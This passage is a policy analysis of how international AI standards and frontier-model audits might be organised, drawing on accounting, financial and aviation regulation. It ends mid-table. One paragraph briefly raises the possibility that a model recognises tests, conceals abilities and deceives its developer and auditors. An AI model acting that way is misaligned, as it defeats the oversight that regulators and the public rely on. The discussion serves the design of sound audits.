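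The board issued its first two standards in June 2023, and IOSCO again urged regulators to use them, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards*. Governance & Accountability Institute's *Making the Standards Work Together* (2026) reports that by November 2026 more than 45 jurisdictions were adopting the standards or moving towards adoption. They have spread much faster than the accounting standards did, but the count includes jurisdictions that have only begun the process.

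Countries also differ in how firmly they commit to the standards. Britain's rules for listed companies apply from January 2027, but a company may depart from the standards if it explains why, according to Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026). The regulator had earlier proposed making the climate disclosures compulsory. Nigeria adopted the standards unchanged but postponed the compulsory date by a year, to 2028. Oyerinde and Olatubosun (2026), in *Fourteen Months to Go*, point out that a bank in Lagos must now meet the same requirements as one in London or Sydney with much less data.

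The two largest Western markets have not adopted the ISSB's sustainability standards. The EU wrote its own, which also cover a company's effects on people and the environment, and no American rule requires companies to use the ISSB's. The new board also has to replace its start-up funding, which ends in 2026. The foundation is looking for temporary funding until the jurisdictions that use the standards pay enough to support the board.

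## What lets one body become the default reference?

A standard is more useful to a government when other governments already use it. The order in which countries adopt a standard can therefore matter as much as its quality, as a small model shows.

In a simple model, there are five jurisdictions, one large with a weight of 3 and four small with a weight of 1 each. Each values its home standard at 2.5. It values a common standard at the total weight of the other adopters, because its companies no longer have to repeat tests and paperwork in those markets. A jurisdiction switches if it values the common standard more than its own.

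| Who has already adopted | The next jurisdiction's choice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 or 2.5 | Nobody moves |
| Two small ones | 2 or 2.5 | Everyone else stays out |
| Three small ones | 3 or 2.5 | The fourth follows |
| The large one | At least 3, or 2.5 | All four small ones follow |
| All four small ones, but the large one's home standard is worth 5 to it | 4 or 5 | The large one stays out |

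If everyone adopts, the large jurisdiction gets 4 and each small one gets 6, so all five do better than the 2.5 they started with. The small ones can start the process only if three of them adopt together, and each of the three gets 2 until the fourth joins. The large one can start it alone, and although it gets nothing at first, it can expect the others to follow. The EU did roughly this in accounting when it made IFRS compulsory for listed companies.

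A large jurisdiction that values its home standard at 5 has no reason to join. The four small jurisdictions can still share the common standard, but each gets 3 instead of 6. They would accept a text that suited them less if it brought the large one in, and the large one needs only slightly more than 1 extra point to join. A holdout can therefore influence a standard it hasn't adopted, as the United States did while the IASB was trying to bring IFRS closer to American rules.

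The model assumes that switching costs nothing, that every adopter enforces the standard equally well, and that a jurisdiction adopts all of it or none, whereas real governments leave out the parts they dislike. Companies make no choices in the model, although a developer may follow a standard years before any law mentions it. The model's main limitation is that it starts with a single common standard already on offer, so it does not explain who wrote that standard or why governments are considering it rather than another.

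### Who gets their way inside the body

*The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) examines who shapes the text of standards in fields where one private body is already focal, meaning that everyone with a stake in the subject turns to it first. Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence there depends on how well its own institutions fit the international one, and not simply on its economic power. They call this fit institutional complementarity in *Standards for global markets* (2010).

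In ISO and IEC, a committee settles the scope of a standard early and does not normally reopen that decision, so companies need to hear about a project soon after it starts. They also need their country's experts to agree on a position, because a committee tries to accommodate each national body's technical objections but cannot do so when a country's experts contradict each other.

European countries usually have one national standards body each, organised much like ISO. That body has good reason to pass on news and combine its members' views. The United States has several hundred specialised standards organisations, including about 300 trade and industry associations. They compete with one another, earn much of their income by selling standards, and share what they know about ISO only with their own members. In accounting the positions are reversed. The American standard setter, FASB, closely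 resembles the IASB, while Europe's national systems are fragmented.

Büthe and Mattli tested the theory with two business surveys. The product standards survey, from 2001 and 2002, drew 1,385 responses from companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The accounting survey, reported in *Assessing the IASB* (Büthe and Mattli, 2008), covered 749 senior finance executives at listed companies in the United States, Germany, France and Britain.

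| Field | Answer | US companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Standards should come mainly from the international level | 52% | 93% |
| Products | We know about a draft by the public enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Products | We often ask our national standards body for help | 3% | 16% |
| Accounting | Standards should come mainly from the international level | 58% | 76% |
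| Accounting | We know about a draft by the time it is open for comment | 56% | 67% |
| Accounting | Comment letters are effective | 93% | 51% |
| Accounting | The IASB's accountability is good or very good | 75% | 38% |

The results for products fit the theory well. American companies found more often than European ones that a new proposal differed from their existing practice, which put them at a disadvantage from the start. They were also 11.5 percentage points more likely than similar European companies to be rarely or never involved. Company size made no difference to involvement once the analysis controlled for factors such as exports and switching costs. Few American or European companies often asked their government to step in.

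American standards bodies and companies had a simpler explanation for Europe's success, complaining that European countries voted as a bloc in organisations where the United States has one vote, according to AICGS (2011), an institute for German studies in Washington. Bloc voting may well have helped, but it can't easily explain why American companies heard about drafts later.

The accounting evidence is weaker. *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, a chapter of the 2011 book, concludes that American companies are considerably more successful than European ones at influencing IFRS. But the European companies in the survey heard about drafts earlier, which should have given them the advantage. The survey also measured whether executives thought a letter would work, not whether the IASB changed anything because of one. Only 18 percent of the American companies used IFRS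 for any of their reporting, so many had less reason to be disappointed.

The adoption model suggests another explanation for the American advantage. The United States had not adopted IFRS and the IASB wanted it to, so the board had reason to listen to Americans. The European Commission, by contrast, got a rule changed within days by threatening to drop part of the standards, eight months after the survey closed. Good domestic organisation helps a country in ordinary drafting, but the government of a large market can override the process when it cares enough.

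The political scientist Daniel Drezner holds a similar position. According to Bach's (2007) review of his book *All Politics Is Global*, Drezner argues that great powers still decide how governments regulate the world economy, and that their power comes from the size and diversity of their internal markets. Büthe and Mattli reply that the United States and Europe are about equally powerful, so power cannot explain why one does consistently worse in ISO. Their reply works well for the United States and Europe, but it explains little about Kenya or Singapore.

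Other critics are more concerned with accountability. Albrow (2011), in *Who Rules the Global Rule Makers?*, notes that Büthe and Mattli recommend Europe's mixture of public and private rule-making, although critics often accuse European institutions of being undemocratic. He contrasts their book with one by Frank Vibert, who doubts that national and international institutions can be matched, because national ones vary so much and change so quickly. Vibert would have outside experts monitor and challenge the experts inside a rule-making body. This idea is appealing for AI because many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that sell them.

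The theory's main limitation for AI is that it assumes a focal body. SC 42 comes closest to being one for management standards, and Singapore's success there fits the theory, since one of the two agencies behind its proposal is also its national standards body. But several public bodies are issuing competing texts on testing frontier models. Standards for services may offer a better comparison than those for manufactured goods. In *Beyond the Transatlantic Divide*, Graz and Hauert find several patterns of authority in service standards rather than a simple contest between America and Europe.

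### How a body becomes focal

*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) explains why governments so often stay with the body they have. A government with a new problem first tries the obvious institution, such as the World Health Organization when an unknown virus appears. If that does not work well enough, it looks for another existing institution, then tries to change the rules of one, and creates a new one only as a last resort. It stops at the first acceptable option instead of comparing them all. New institutions are rare and mostly follow a breakdown or a major crisis.

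AI seems to contradict this theory, because governments set up the institutes, the Network and WAICO between 2023 and 2026 without waiting for a disaster. But most of these were small steps. The Network began without a secretariat or voting rules, and nearly all the institutes only advise. WAICO is harder to reconcile with the theory because it has a treaty and a council.

If Jupille and colleagues are right, SC 42 can become the default by publishing a standard good enough that governments stop looking for alternatives, even if it isn't the best possible one. Its management standard may be good enough, but its work on testing has not been, since governments have already gone elsewhere for that.

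### The Brussels effect

A large market can also spread its own rules without any international body. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this name to the way companies and governments outside the EU come to follow EU rules. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it:

- The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- The regulator has the skill and authority to write rules and enforce them.
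- The government wants strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Capital can move.
- Companies would rather follow one set of rules everywhere than make different products for different markets.

When these conditions hold, companies choose to follow the strictest rules everywhere they operate, which is the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply ask them to.

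The adoption model shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the four small jurisdictions share a standard, which gives each of them 3, and the large one then offers them its own. The first to switch would also get 3, from the large market, so it has no reason to prefer either standard. But once one switches, the remaining three get only 2 each, and any of them would get 4 by switching too. All four can end up on the large jurisdiction's standard even if their own was better.

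In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. Makers of medical devices would probably sell one compliant version everywhere, while makers of credit-scoring systems were less likely to do so because their markets are more regional. Developers of large general models might also build in EU requirements, so that products made from those models would comply by default. Maintaining two versions can be expensive, especially if they have to differ from early in development.

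The results since then are mixed. Most of the best-known American developers signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, and Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported in July that the Act was changing company rules from Washington to Tokyo. The signatures are probably the better evidence, although several of those companies already had safety frameworks and may have had to change little. A developer also has good reason to test a model's dangerous capabilities once and use the results everywhere.

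On the other side, CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* points to American pressure and Europe's own wish for more innovation. Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to their digital rules. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, thinks it is increasingly obvious that the AI Act will not become a global model the way the EU's data protection law did. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act mostly sets procedures, leaves much open and deals with a very uncertain technology. Its influence would come through cooperation and learning between regulators rather than companies copying a fixed rule.

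El Mostrador's *Geopolítica de la IA (XV)* (2026) raises a different objection, that being able to regulate a technology is not the same as being able to produce it. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and about $20.4 billion in Europe. This gap matters less than it seems, because Bradford's theory depends on where the customers are rather than the investors. But when most leading developers are American, their government has the means and a motive to resist European rules on their behalf.

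The effect will probably be stronger for testing and record-keeping than for decisions about release. A developer can reuse a test report in every market, but it can also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a similar effect by accident because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones, the kind of problem Bradford calls technical non-divisibility. But the United States had published no rule for other governments to copy.

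A Brussels effect in AI might not help an international standards body. In accounting, the EU used its market to support the IASB's standards, but for the AI Act it preferred a European standard to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that follow European rules worldwide will therefore spread that standard rather than one from SC 42.

### Seven factors and six bodies

Together, the model, the two theories and the history of accounting suggest seven things that help a body become the default reference:

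- Citation by a large market gives others a reason to follow. A dominant buyer can sometimes do the same job by demanding certificates from its suppliers, but Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models have customers in so many industries that no single buyer has this power.
- An early, usable text gives governments something to cite while they are still deciding.
- Technical skill helps a body notice when a test no longer works.
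- Access to the models lets it try out a test before recommending it.
- Stable funding keeps the text up to date and makes it harder for one donor to dictate its content.
- Acceptance by rivals lets governments that distrust each other use the same document.
- A body that enforces the text makes companies follow it in practice. This can be a different body from the one that writes it.

| Factor | SC 42 | The Network | US CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | WAICO |
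|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation by a large market | Weak: the EU declined to cite its main standard | None | Some: it supports federal purchasing | None known | Strong: it applies the EU's own law and code | None |
| Early, usable text | Yes for management, no for frontier tests | Yes, for automated tests only | Yes, but mostly drafts | Software more than texts | Yes, the code of July 2025 | None |
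| Technical skill | Broad, but few frontier developers took part | Strong in some members | Strong, with a small staff | Strong, with over 100 technical staff | Moderate: many staff are not testers | Not yet shown |
| Access to models | None | Only through its members | Yes, if developers agree | Yes, if developers agree | Yes, by law | None known |
| Stable funding | Fairly good: members pay, and standards earn money | Depends on its members | Poor: small budget and no law behind it | Good at present, but ministers decide | Good: the AI Act gives it permanent duties | Unknown |
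| Acceptance by rivals | Best: China and the US both vote | Limited: no Chinese member | Poor: its mandate is American dominance | Good among allies | Mixed: US companies signed the code, but Washington resists EU rules | Mixed: 38 signatories, but not the US |
| A body that enforces | Auditors only | None | None for its guidelines | None | Yes, the Office itself | None |

Of these factors, citation and enforcement do the most to make a text the default within a market. International accounting standards existed for decades before the EU cited them, and until then most large companies could ignore them. The AI Office is well ahead on both citation and enforcement. SC 42 leads on acceptance by rivals, which decides how far a text can spread beyond a single market.

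Timing matters more in AI than the adoption model suggests. Many countries have no standard of their own for testing AI, so they give up little by adopting somebody else's. In the model, if a home standard is worth only 0.5 to each small jurisdiction, a single small adopter is enough to bring in the rest. These countries may adopt the first usable text, especially if it comes with training. SpeakUp, a company blog, argues that China is aiming WAICO at countries that the EU and the United States are not actively courting. But WAICO does not yet have a text to offer them.

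### Why access and acceptance rarely go together

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. The first is the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, most of which later joined the Network. Responsiveness here means keeping up with changes in the technology.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
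|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| Countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

No group scores well on everything. Fort based the scores on his own judgement before the Network's first meeting, but the pattern has held up. Fort advised giving each group the work that suits it. The Seoul signatories would write safety thresholds, the United States and China would agree on incident response plans, and the widest group would work on subjects such as shared interpretability methods.

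The Network has not followed this plan, because its members have avoided thresholds altogether. Although they have similar values and plenty of expertise, they have evidently not agreed on how much risk is acceptable. Fort also wanted the institutes to take part in all three groups to keep their work consistent, but this is difficult while they have no vote in SC 42 or formal link to it.

Getting access to unreleased models conflicts with winning acceptance in other countries. Finding out whether a test works on the most capable models requires running it on them, and a few companies decide who may do so before release. A company that shares an unreleased model will want few outsiders to see it, and its government may treat the results as secret, but experts in other countries need those results before they can trust the test. Inviting Chinese specialists to examine an unreleased American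 model would make the findings more credible in Beijing, but the developer would probably not share its next model.

CAISI is the clearest example, since it can test American models but now publishes little about them. SC 42, by contrast, is acceptable to both China and the United States, but no developer would send an unreleased model to a committee with 45 participating countries.

The AI Office can act without a developer's goodwill. The Commission can fine the developer, and it can also restrict or recall a general-purpose model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about the model's developer. But these powers make the Office less acceptable abroad, because a government that had no say in the AI Act has little reason to let the EU decide which American or Chinese models are dangerous.

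Britain's institute comes closest to having both access to AI models and acceptance by other governments. Those governments have less reason to see it as a threat because it publishes much of its work and cannot fine anyone. But most of the models it needs are American, so it could lose access if the US government objected.

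## How well do accounting and financial regulation serve as models for AI?

Several American proposals for overseeing frontier AI borrow from the rules for company accounts and stockbrokers. The comparison had official support under the previous administration. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, called the system for checking financial accounts "an obvious referent" for AI.

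Listed companies in the United States prepare their accounts under FASB's standards, and outside audit firms examine them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, writes the auditing standards, inspects the audit firms and can punish them. The SEC supervises FASB, the PCAOB and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices brokers.

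### The case for the comparison

Audits exist because outsiders cannot check most of what a company says about itself. An investor cannot count the stock in a manufacturer's warehouse, and a hospital buying an AI model cannot see how the developer tested it. Publishing more information helps only up to a point, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). An auditor can examine them in private and publish a conclusion. The need for audits is at least as great in AI as in accounting, since developers that give outsiders confidential information can still influence what those outsiders examine and publish.

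Comparable reports also spare users from repeating the same checks. If 1,000 hospitals each examined six developers, they would carry out 6,000 examinations, but six audits to a common standard could serve them all. Something similar happened in finance, according to the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*). American laws of 1933 and 1934 made companies that sold shares to the public report their finances regularly in a standard format. Banks then began to ask borrowers for the same reports, as did investors thinking of buying a smaller company. In the research on IFRS, however, investors gained mainly where governments had tightened enforcement. The hospitals would likewise save money only if they had good reason to believe the audits.

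The remaining claim is that private experts can write the rules while a public body keeps the final say. FASB writes accounting standards under the SEC's authority, so the SEC doesn't have to employ every expert it relies on. NTIA judged that this arrangement had worked relatively well, though others have criticized it.

This claim transfers least easily to AI. The accountants who drew up the first American principles were mostly writing down methods that businesses had developed over centuries, while developers of frontier AI have had only a few years. O'Reilly co-directs a project that began preparatory work in 2024 for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". A year later the project acknowledged that it had made little progress because it was hard to find a standard language for such a new technology. It now focuses on the logs and performance data that companies already collect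 for their own use. A government could copy the institutions of accounting fairly quickly, but those institutions would have far fewer established methods to write down.

### Four differences, and how far they matter

**Accounts mostly describe the past, while AI evaluations are used to predict behaviour.** Suppose an auditor picks 300 of last year's invoices at random and finds no errors. If 1 percent of all invoices were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. An evaluator who tries 300 prompts and sees no dangerous answers can make the same calculation, but the result applies only to prompts like those. Future users may ask for something nobody thought of, or connect the model to new tools.

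Defenders of the comparison can reply that accounts contain many predictions too. A car maker must estimate future warranty claims, and a bank must estimate how many borrowers won't repay. Auditors examine how the company made each estimate and compare its earlier estimates with what happened. The same approach could work for common AI failures, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. It works badly for a rare catastrophe, since there may be no earlier cases to compare with.

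**A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.** Inventory does not change when an auditor inspects it, but managers may hide things, so auditors use methods such as arriving unannounced or asking the company's bank directly how much money is in the account. Evaluators could likewise study records of real use or examine a model's internal workings. But accounting has no close equivalent of a model that conceals an ability and may deceive its own developer as well as the auditor, which would lead managers to sign a false statement in good faith.

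**Accounting standards are public, but some AI test material has to stay secret.** If a developer can read the test questions, it may train its model to answer them, and a detailed test for biological weapons could teach someone how to make one. The usual solution is to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions private, as examiners do. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to a company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. That is a reasonable compromise within one country, but it is harder to defend abroad, where a government may have to accept another country's verdict without seeing the evidence.

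**Companies adopted common accounting rules partly because they wanted foreign capital.** Daimler-Benz accepted American rules in exchange for access to American investors. It is less clear what would attract an AI developer, though access to investors might. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic is preparing to raise more than $100 billion from the public and warns in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity. But shareholders can lose only the money they invest, so they will want to know about risks to the company. A disaster could also hurt millions of people who own no shares.

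Insurers and government buyers could add some pressure, and Brundage and colleagues recommend using both. The closest substitute for foreign capital as an incentive is probably permission to sell in a large market. Only a government can withhold that permission, so a private AI standard would need public backing much earlier than the first international accounting standards did.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

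*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write and revise standards for AI audits. It argues that fixed standards can do harm, because inconsistent and outdated documents multiply and companies ignore them. Between mid-2022 and the end of 2023, developers gave chatbots new underlying models, image generation and links to other software. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits of the model had not considered. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone releases a better tool for designing biological molecules.

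The board would also have auditors examine how a company trains its models and whether employees can raise concerns, as aviation and nuclear inspectors do. The proposal's strongest argument is that standards need constant revision. But if the board changes its standards every few months, this year's audit will be hard to compare with last year's, and comparability was one reason for copying accounting.

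Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
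- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The levels would help a buyer distinguish between two favourable reports, one by an auditor who interviewed staff and inspected training records and the other by an auditor who read documents the company had chosen. The plan would also make an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer held. A new body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards for auditors, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

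Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would decide which models count as frontier models, write the tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

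The body would at first consult developers about the tests, but would later write its own and keep them private, perhaps revising them every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough, which is a much larger role than policing brokers. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan inside the government, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). An independent regulator would report to the SEC, and the AI and finance industries would both help to set safety standards. Officials had not decided what it would test or who would pay for it. There was a legal reason to choose the SEC, even though the new body would examine models for biological risks. The SEC is the only federal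 agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, according to Fortune (2026). That authority comes from securities regulation, so Congress would probably still have to pass a law before such a body could keep a model off the market.

The newest proposal uses a stock exchange's listing rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. They would require an annual independent examination and public reports on a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (1 December 2026).

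The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) has used this method before. It proposed requiring its listed companies to publish certain long-term policies (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2019), and the SEC has approved its present listing principles (LTSE, *Listing Standards*). A company that breaks the exchange's standards can lose its listing (doc.surf, *Long-Term Stock Exchange*). Delisting would therefore penalize violations without a new law, but only for companies that choose to list there. A developer that disliked the rule could list on another exchange.

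| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts, for comparison | FASB | Audit firms | The company pays its auditor | The SEC, and the PCAOB for auditors |
| AI audit standards board | The board | Independent auditors | The core proposal names nobody | The core proposal names nobody |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A body like the PCAOB, with government approval | Private auditors | Unsettled, but preferably not each developer directly | The new body, by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation |
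| Hassabis's plan | The standards body | The same body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Mostly industry | Nobody at first, but later a model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Treasury version | The new regulator, with both industries | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Stock exchange filing | The exchange, if the SEC approves | An independent examiner | Probably the listed company | The exchange, by delisting |

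### Industry money and valuable secrets

Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but only if the government resolves several problems at the start.

The most familiar problem is financial conflicts of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the crisis damaged public trust in that arrangement. FINRA tries to guard against such conflicts by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually gives less weight to the public's priorities. Counting seats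 would not reveal this drift, because those members would still be classified as public.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate the work into three parts: deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, providing shared testing equipment, and running the evaluations. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the first, while AI companies could pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Hassabis would have one organisation both set the definitions and run the evaluations, whereas accounting keeps those jobs separate.

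Nguyen and colleagues' funding rule is stricter than accounting's, but listed companies must pay fees to FASB, so a company that dislikes a standard cannot reduce its contribution. A similar levy on AI developers might give most of the protection Nguyen and colleagues want and would make funding easier. It would not address the shortage of experts who have never worked for a leading developer.

A body with early access to every frontier AI model would hold some of the world's most valuable targets for spies, whereas FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets. The public would learn little if intelligence agencies took control of the body, but another government might discover a dangerous capability first if the body avoided sensitive tests. Strict security rules for evaluators would reduce the risk of theft but make it harder to invite foreign experts.

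The article also stresses that there is no settled science of frontier evaluation. A well-designed board can manage disagreement about tests, but it cannot make a poor test informative. Other plans share this weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan OpenAI published in June specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure a model or set a threshold.

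### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares frontier models with aircraft, cars and drugs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argues that transparency laws made sense while the risks were unclear but are no longer enough. He wants mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model or withdraw one already on sale, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

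Aviation regulation is a closer model than accounting in one respect, because aviation regulators, like AI evaluators, have to predict how a product will behave. However, AI still lacks the long safety record that aviation regulators rely on.

The two plans differ less in practice than in name. Amodei would accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis expects his tests to become compulsory. They disagree mainly about who makes the final decision, and when. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei's regulator could block releases from its first day of operation, while Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. Amodei has the better argument on timing if dangerous models already exist. Hassabis can reply that a regulator with an unproven test might block a harmless model or give a dangerous one government approval.

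Anthropic (2026) set out a detailed framework that pays close attention to the problems of auditing. Within six months of the law's passage, a developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator, who could see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. An industry-wide fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a single client. The government could also rate evaluators and assign the best at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. In financial auditing, by contrast, companies normally choose their own auditors.

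The framework is less firm about blocking a model. It offers policymakers several options, including one that requires the agency to ask a court. A draft bill that became public in October takes that route, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Developers might also pay the evaluators. Anthropic says the bill represents its framework, but a regulator that must first persuade a judge has much less power than the comparison with aviation implies.

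The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an American advocacy group, gives the government a larger role. Officials would examine each developer from the outset. Accredited private auditors might later share that work, but only officials could impose binding consequences. Standards could never fall below a level already set. This would stop industry pressure from gradually weakening them, but it could also keep a requirement in place after it proved useless.

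### The administration prefers voluntary audits

The White House has so far chosen something weaker than any of these regulators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers: a company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

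The layers resemble a listed company's internal controls, but the accord has no counterpart to the public institutions that oversee such a company. It sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not say what an auditor must test. Companies choose their own auditors, who need no licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company for breaking a public promise, though a breach is hard to show when the promise is vague. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, or those who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't.

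Officials met the companies again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because the auditors will start a month before the standards are due. The White House did not say that the standards would be the same for every company.

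The next decision may depend on Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton, with FTC head Andrew Ferguson as one of its vice chairs. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the federal government's responsibilities (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). Its charter reportedly treats industry as the main manager of risk and directs the task force to consider how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The task force's work could continue beyond the deadline or pass to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

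In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton compares AI with aviation and finance, saying that the United States promoted flying and safety together, and that the SEC promoted both investment and investor protection. He also thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. His examples fit the present policy poorly, because airlines and listed companies have to obey their regulators. Liability law acts mostly after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

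Bessent appears to have moved in the same direction. In July he was behind the plan for a regulator, but by October he was calling on the industry to police itself. Trump likewise described the accord as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). However, the administration has not publicly ruled out a body like FINRA, and the accord says turning its commitments into law may make sense (The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). Clayton's report could still revive the plan for a regulator.

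### What would an American body do to an international standard?

Hassabis presents his standards body, which could test frontier models from any country, as a first step towards shared international standards. Axios reports that he, Amodei and a third AI leader all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge.

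Accounting gives those governments a reason to be cautious. The IASB spent years bringing its standards closer to American ones, but the United States still kept its own for American companies. The same could happen with AI. Once an American AI body had its own tests, staff and legal standing, Congress would have little reason to replace it with a committee in which the United States has one vote.

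Other countries would also find it harder to manage without the United States in AI than they did in accounting. They could build a system around IFRS because they had thousands of companies of their own to apply it to. Most leading AI developers are American, so an American body would see most frontier models before anyone else. Foreign institutes would need the same access to check its results or develop better tests.

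The SEC accepts IFRS accounts from foreign companies. An American AI body could likewise accept a British or Japanese test report, and ask those countries to accept its own. The institutes would first have to agree on tasks and software, because joint Korean and Singaporean tests showed that two laboratories can score the same agent very differently. The American body would also have to show its partners enough of its private tests for them to trust the results.

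Voluntary audits could bring an international standard into use sooner. The auditors the companies hire this month will need criteria to audit against, and ISO/IEC 42001 already has certifiers and a published list of requirements. It would cover the accord's management controls reasonably well, but not the models themselves. If each auditor instead uses the developer's own policy, foreign regulators will receive reports they cannot compare.

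## Would one standard setter be better than several?

One way to let regulators compare reports is to have a single body write the standards for everyone. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined this idea three years before the first national institute opened. The paper defines centralisation as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of a subject under one global institution. The degree varies, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and environmental policy much less so. The paper draws six considerations from the history of such arrangements.

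| Consideration | Which way it points | A case from history |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules |
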